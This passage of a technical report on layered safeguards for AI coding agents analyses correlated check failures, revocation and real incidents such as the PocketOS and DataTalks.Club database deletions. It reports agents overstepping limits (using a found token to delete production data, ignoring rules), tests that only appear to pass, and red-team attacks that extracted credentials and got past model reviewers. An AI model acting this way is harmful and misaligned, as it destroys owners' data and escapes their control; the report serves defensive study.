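The combined rate is about twenty times higher, although each layer tested alone still misses 10%. The same illustrative figures also show where improvement would help:

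| Change | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Add a fourth layer that the same cause disables | 2.00% |
| Halve each layer's independent misses | 2.01% |
| Halve the shared cause, with each layer still missing 10% | 1.07% |

Dung and Mai (2025) make the same argument about AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They conclude that research should often favour a method with uncorrelated failures over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

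Layers can also miss the same requests without any common fault, because some requests are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for a system that writes code and a check that reviews it, and the formula works equally well for two checks:

```
P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + covariance
```

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the two checks tend to miss the same requests. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. The wrong settings file is an extreme case, since every layer is certain to miss it.

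*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on agents' tool calls fail together, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and one model | 1.4% | 1.3% |
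| Two models | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second model helped much less than its own miss rate suggested. Similarly, adding text patterns for cloud services reduced the patterns' own misses by about a quarter, but caught nothing that a group of three models had missed.

Yang found no sign that the patterns and the models tended to fail on the same cases, but could not establish that their failures were independent. The tests included no attacks adapted to the checks, and the patterns missed 53% of cases in a set mostly outside their intended subject. The results support combining different types of check. They provide little evidence about combining a gateway with an admission policy, since both apply fixed rules and the same people often write both.

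### Shared causes of failure

| Shared cause | What can fail together | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator credential | Every layer whose policy it can edit | Different administrators for the cloud organisation, the cluster and the gateway |
| One policy repository | Every layer that takes its rules from it, after one bad merge | A different owner for each layer's rules, and releases at different times |
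| One wrong assumption about identity | Every rule that recognises agents in the same way | Rules for all callers on the few things that must never happen |

Podala Narasimha recommends that organisations using several clouds keep their policies in a single repository so that the rules are the same everywhere. But if the gateway and admission control both read their permitted namespaces from one list, mistakenly adding production to that list makes both layers allow it. A reasonable compromise is to share ordinary settings and write the most important prohibitions separately for each layer.

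His example admission policy overlooks the tool servers that make an agent's changes, and this wrong assumption about identity can spread to other controls. He also proposes audit-log alerts that filter for agent identities. If those filters overlook the tool servers too, the same mistake lets a harmful change through and keeps it out of the alerts. He says the policy still holds when an agent calls the API server directly with a stolen token, but the policy wouldn't match a request made with the tool server's token, which is the more useful one to steal.

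### Testing one layer at a time

To verify that the layers work independently, Podala Narasimha proposes disabling the layers above each enforcement point and confirming that it prevents the harm alone. For the production shutdown, a team could do this in a disposable copy of the cluster:

1. Send the request with every layer in place. The gateway should refuse it and log the reason.
2. Make the gateway allow everything and send the request again through the tool server. RBAC should refuse it.
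3. Give the tool server's account permission to scale workloads in production. Admission control should refuse the request with the policy's own message.
4. Turn off the admission policy as well. The request should now succeed. If it doesn't, something else was blocking it, and the earlier refusals may not have come from the layers under test.

The deletion needs the same test for cloud IAM, and the script for network policy. The test requests should follow the agent's normal route, because a test using the agent's own account would miss the gap in Podala Narasimha's printed policy.

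For each administrator credential and policy repository, the team should also list the layers that somebody could change with it. This takes an afternoon and needs no test cluster.

These tests show whether each layer stops the requests that testers thought to try. To measure how often the layers miss the same request, a team needs many varied requests and a record of every layer's decision on each one, including what later layers would have decided if an earlier layer had not refused it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests get through, the team would need to try about 3,000 and see every one blocked. That result would apply only to requests like those in the test.

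### Logs and revocation

Because prevention will sometimes fail, the team must be able to notice harmful actions and stop the agent. Podala Narasimha links the user's request, the model and tool calls, any approval and the API server's audit event in a single trace. He considers a burst of refusals at the gateway a strong sign of injection. If the API server's log shows a change from a tool server's account and the gateway's log has no matching call, somebody has bypassed the gateway. The agent and its tool servers must not be able to delete these logs.

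He also recommends a rehearsed procedure to disable an agent. It revokes the agent's service account and its link to the cloud role, shuts down its pods, cuts off its network access and ends its gateway sessions. He says revoking the agent's identity and gateway sessions is enough even if its pods keep running.

Removing the agent's link to its cloud role may not be enough, because this stops the agent from getting new credentials but doesn't cancel those it already has. Credentials for an AWS role last one hour by default, and administrators can extend this to 12. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to end existing sessions by attaching a deny policy to the role. The policy doesn't apply to anyone who assumes the role afterwards, so the team should remove the link before attaching the policy. Otherwise, the agent can start a new session.

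The deny policy applies to everything that uses the role. If five agents share a storage server, denying its role stops all five, whereas the gateway can cut off the misbehaving one alone. Separate roles limit permissions and also make revocation more precise. Whoever responds to the incident needs permission to edit the role's policies, which no agent should have.

AWS's *Revoke user access*, which covers people who sign in through its identity service, assumes that a suitable deny policy exists before the incident and recommends automating the revocation steps. Even a fast response doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If somebody has merged its pull request, the GitOps controller will keep applying the change until somebody reverts it.

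### What the layers cost

The most obvious drawback is that these controls can block work. Network rules can keep out documentation and packages, and Podala Narasimha's design can withhold useful details from the agent that plans changes. In that design, a separate agent reads the logs and passes the planner a summary. This protects the planner from injected instructions, but if the summary omits a missing file's exact name, the planner can't make the repair.

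Automated checks add little delay. Uppala's proxy took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, while a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond. Heavy load is a bigger concern. *ARACDE* (2026) describes a database access-control system that sends its decisions to a central service running Cedar, a policy language. The paper reports that the service answered 99% of requests within 15 milliseconds at 1,000 requests per second, but beyond 1,400 it ran out of connections and 10.5% of requests failed. If a gateway refuses calls whenever its policy service fails, an overload like this would stop many agents at once. Human approval usually takes much longer than any automated check, which matters during an outage.

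Somebody also has to maintain the policies, and a new tool may need a gateway rule, a role, a network rule and an admission rule, often from different teams. Software can draft some of these changes. For example, OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that Red Hat plans to add to its AI platform, starts with strict rules, collects the agent's refused requests and proposes changes for a person to accept or reject. But if an attacker controls the agent, its refused requests can lead to proposals for the access the attacker wants, and a busy reviewer could approve them. Rules that must always hold should therefore be kept outside this process.

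Policies in different layers can also become inconsistent, and Podala Narasimha's examples already are. His tiers let an agent restart a service in staging with only a notification, but his gateway policy has no rule that permits restarts outside production, so the gateway would refuse the restart. The tiers also let an agent delete a workload in staging after approval, while his admission policy forbids agents to delete workloads anywhere. If a team copied all three, the gateway and admission policies would block actions that the tiers allow.

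Those mismatches make the system too strict, so users will report them. If a policy becomes too loose, the other layers may still refuse the same requests, so nobody notices the problem until one of them fails too. The layer-by-layer tests can detect this, so the team should repeat them whenever a policy, a tool server or the cluster's version changes.

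## Accidents and security reviews

In two accidents in early 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database, and the backups its owner was relying on were lost with it. Both owners published detailed accounts, so we can work out which controls would have blocked the deletion.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It ran on Railway, a cloud platform, and its developers used Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent was running Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production data to Friday 24 April. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

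The agent was doing routine work in staging when it found a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, and didn't know it could also delete production volumes. Railway's API deleted the volume after a single request, without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

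Crane blames Cursor's built-in rules and his own project's rules, both of which the agent ignored. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, although a careful engineer would have recognised that the same caution applied. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the events. Crane doesn't mention an approval prompt.

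Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the request but disagrees about the tokens and the backups.

Crane says every Railway token has full power. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious, and this token covered the whole account. A narrower token might not have helped. It would have worked in fewer places, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that can manage domains without also being able to delete volumes. If Crane needed the token for production domains, one limited to production could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

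Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps its own off-site copies in case of disaster. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane had gone back to the three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane and Railway's chief executive both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

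Some reports describe a worse outcome. Techzine says PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". Both match what Crane knew in the first two days. The later statements are more reliable on this point because Crane himself confirmed the recovery, even though he had good reason to complain.

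Other customers couldn't count on the same help. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for the recovery of a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the recovery period to API deletions.

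### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February his agent, Claude Code, deleted the platform that stored two and a half years of students' work. Fortune (2026) reported the accident in March. Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and adds details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

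He was moving a second website to AWS and put it in the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate. Then several small mistakes combined:

1. Grigorev had changed laptops, and Terraform's state file, its record of what it has built, was still on the old one. Terraform therefore planned to build everything again.
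2. The agent was running without permission prompts and began applying the plan while he was still wondering why it was so long. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, to show him the list first and to leave production alone.
4. He copied an archive with the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, where the old state replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
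5. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time and proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev agreed, because he thought the file listed only duplicates.

The command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. Deleting the database also deleted its automated backups, including the nightly snapshots. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

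The agent broke the instruction to leave production alone, and Grigorev's approval also failed as a safeguard. He knew which command the agent wanted to run and allowed it. In the first account he writes only that he didn't stop the agent, while in the interview he describes agreeing to the command. He couldn't tell from the command's name what it would delete, because that depended on a file that had changed a few minutes earlier. A list of the resources due for deletion would have included the production database, and he would very likely have refused if he had seen it.

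### Which controls would have refused the deletions

| Control | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that can't delete production data | Refuses the deletion | Refuses the deletion |
| Sandbox that hides stored credentials | The agent never finds the token | No difference, because the agent used credentials meant for the task |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Blocks the request only if the agent has no other need for Railway's API | No difference, because the task needs AWS's API |
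| Policy check on the Terraform plan | No difference | Stops the deletion, if the check also covers `destroy` |
| Kubernetes admission control | No difference | No difference |
| gVisor or a virtual machine | No difference | No difference |

Network policy might not have stopped the agent from using the forgotten token, because PocketOS also kept its staging environment on Railway. If the agent needed Railway's API for its staging work, a rule based on the destination's name would have had to allow it, and the deletion would have used the same address. The rule would have worked only if the agent had reached Railway through a tool server that offered a few safe operations.

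Admission control would not have stopped either deletion, because both agents sent their requests to a cloud provider's API. Their credentials allowed the deletions, so narrower permissions would have been the most useful of the three outside controls.

Grigorev similarly argues that a capable agent can often find another way to do what a blocked command would have done, so an agent working in development should have no path to production at all. He says he hasn't gone that far himself because separate AWS accounts and an approval pipeline would be too much work for one person.

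### Deletion protection and independent backups

Narrower permissions and deletion protection prevent a deletion, while backups only allow recovery afterwards. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in AWS and the equivalent setting in Terraform. With AWS's protection on, `terraform destroy` would still have removed much of the platform, but AWS would have refused to delete the database. He rebuilt the other parts fairly quickly, so without the 24-hour wait for AWS to restore the data, the platform would probably have been back within hours.

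He points out that somebody can still switch these protections off. Terraform's version is a line in a configuration file that the agent may be able to edit. The agent's role should therefore have no permission to delete the database or to change AWS's protection setting.

A deletion on Railway still stops the service, but the data survives for 48 hours. According to a reply from Railway's support bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the platform emails the workspace's administrators a link that cancels the deletion. An agent that holds only an API token can't easily interfere with that email. The 48-hour period would have turned the PocketOS accident into a short outage, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It wouldn't help a team that took more than two days to notice the loss, for example over a long weekend.

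A backup is independent only if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. Both owners had copies that failed this test. Grigorev now keeps backups in S3, outside Terraform's control, and retains earlier versions. Every night an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query against it, because he had never fully tested a restore before the accident. The backups are still in the same AWS account as the database, so one administrator credential could delete both. A company with paying customers should keep a copy in an account that neither the agent nor the production roles can change.

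Even a sound backup can leave some data unrecovered. Grigorev's database was backed up at 2 a.m. and deleted at about 11 p.m., so restoring the nightly copy alone could have lost about 21 hours of coursework, though he doesn't mention any such loss. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database in July after confusing production with a test environment, and that the backups saved only part of the data.

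### The dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's coding tool, change a system that shows customers their costs, according to four unnamed people cited in the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It confirmed an interruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one region. The Decoder, citing Amazon's statement to Reuters, reports that this was one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment. It also called the claim of a second outage "entirely false", although the newspaper had quoted it as saying that "both instances" were user error.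 A second incident may have happened without affecting any customer-facing service, as Amazon first told the paper.

Amazon and the newspaper's sources both describe loose permissions. Amazon says the engineer had broader access than expected, and the sources say the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. By default Kiro asks before it acts, but that didn't prevent the interruption. A narrower role would have blocked the change, and a second reviewer might have. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Backups would probably have made little difference, since neither side mentions lost data. Too little information is public to judge the other controls.

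Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and the role would have allowed a person to delete the environment too. In its reply, Amazon doesn't address whether an engineer would have chosen to delete it.

### NVIDIA's red-team review

Accidents show how agents fail without an attacker. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how they fail with one. Over six months, the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems in order to find their weaknesses, assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When it managed to exploit an agent, it usually found one or more of four weaknesses:

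- Too many people could use the agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited the agent's outgoing connections.
- Passwords and tokens were in plain text where the agent could read them.

The three controls in the staging example do not cover the first weakness, which concerns who may give the agent orders. An agent that holds its owner's credentials and obeys a stranger is another confused deputy. NVIDIA puts access control first in its recommendations and says that agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

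The review also found that where egress limits were strict, the team had to work through the agent itself, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. The team could still extract credentials, because the agent revealed them in its chat replies. Keeping credentials in a separate tool server can prevent this kind of leak, which network policy can't stop.

NVIDIA found that attackers routinely got past written instructions and models that review other models' actions. It says that controls outside the model are "highly effective" when properly configured, but doesn't report how often they stopped attacks. It also doesn't say how many agents it reviewed, how often attacks succeeded or how often it found each weakness. Most of the agents worked through chat, and the list of weaknesses comes only from agents that the team managed to exploit. NVIDIA also develops OpenShell, one of the sandboxes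 it recommends. The review is good evidence that these weaknesses occur in real deployments and that skilled attackers use them, but it doesn't establish how common they are among coding agents.

### Cyera's 188 cases

The collection of accidents with the widest range of sources comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included two incident databases, the security press and practitioner discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They considered 344 cases verified and relevant to companies, and 188 of these involved harm without an attacker.

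The figure of 188 cases is not fully reliable. Halamish and Tokarev define it in one place as cases without an attacker and in another as cases that involved production systems. Their three categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total. They don't explain the difference or say what made a case count as verified. Several of their examples are complaints that users posted on Claude Code's public issue tracker, and one is a company database left open to the internet, which can happen without an agent. Three incidents each involved a bill of exactly $47,000 from an agent stuck in a loop, so the collection may count the same incident more than once.

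The better-documented cases have other problems. Halamish and Tokarev wrote in late May that PocketOS had permanently lost data, although Crane had announced its recovery a month earlier. They also present the disputed Kiro story as at least two AWS outages linked to AI tools. They omit Amazon's denial, although the AI Incident Database, one of their sources, lists Amazon's reply alongside the press reports.

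The collection is still useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong. Deletion is the largest group, with 65 cases. Another 23 involve damage that is harder to notice, such as invented records or tests that only appear to pass. Access rules and network limits do little to prevent this second kind, because the agent is allowed to write the files it corrupts.

Cyera claims that its recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but it didn't test this. It says requiring approval for irreversible actions would cover most of the deletions. That is plausible for PocketOS, but Grigorev gave such an approval. Cyera also has a commercial interest, since *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes its product for controlling agents. The same article mentions that in July, after the collection closed, OpenAI disclosed that agents under internal evaluation had reached and attacked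 another company's real systems.

### Missing rates and near misses

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they reasonably connect with the spread of coding agents. The rise doesn't show that each agent became riskier, since ten times as many agents in production would cause ten times as many accidents at the same risk per agent. Nobody has published the number of agents with access to production, or the number of commands they run there, so an accident rate can't be calculated from these cases. Press interest also affects the count. After PocketOS, a deleted database was news, while a similar accident a year earlier might have been recorded only in a support ticket.

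Prevented accidents are even harder to count. If PocketOS had used a token that could only manage domains, Railway would have returned an error, the agent would have reported it or tried something else, and Crane would have had no accident to describe. Published accidents therefore come mostly from organisations whose controls were missing or failed, and they can't show how often the same controls work elsewhere.

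Private logs already hold evidence of how often access controls stop harmful deletions by agents. A cloud provider's audit log can record each refused deletion and the role used to request it. A company could publish the number of refused deletions by agents and the total number of requests those agents made. Someone would have to check a sample of the refusals, because some refused requests are harmless and some harmful ones come from people using the agent's role.
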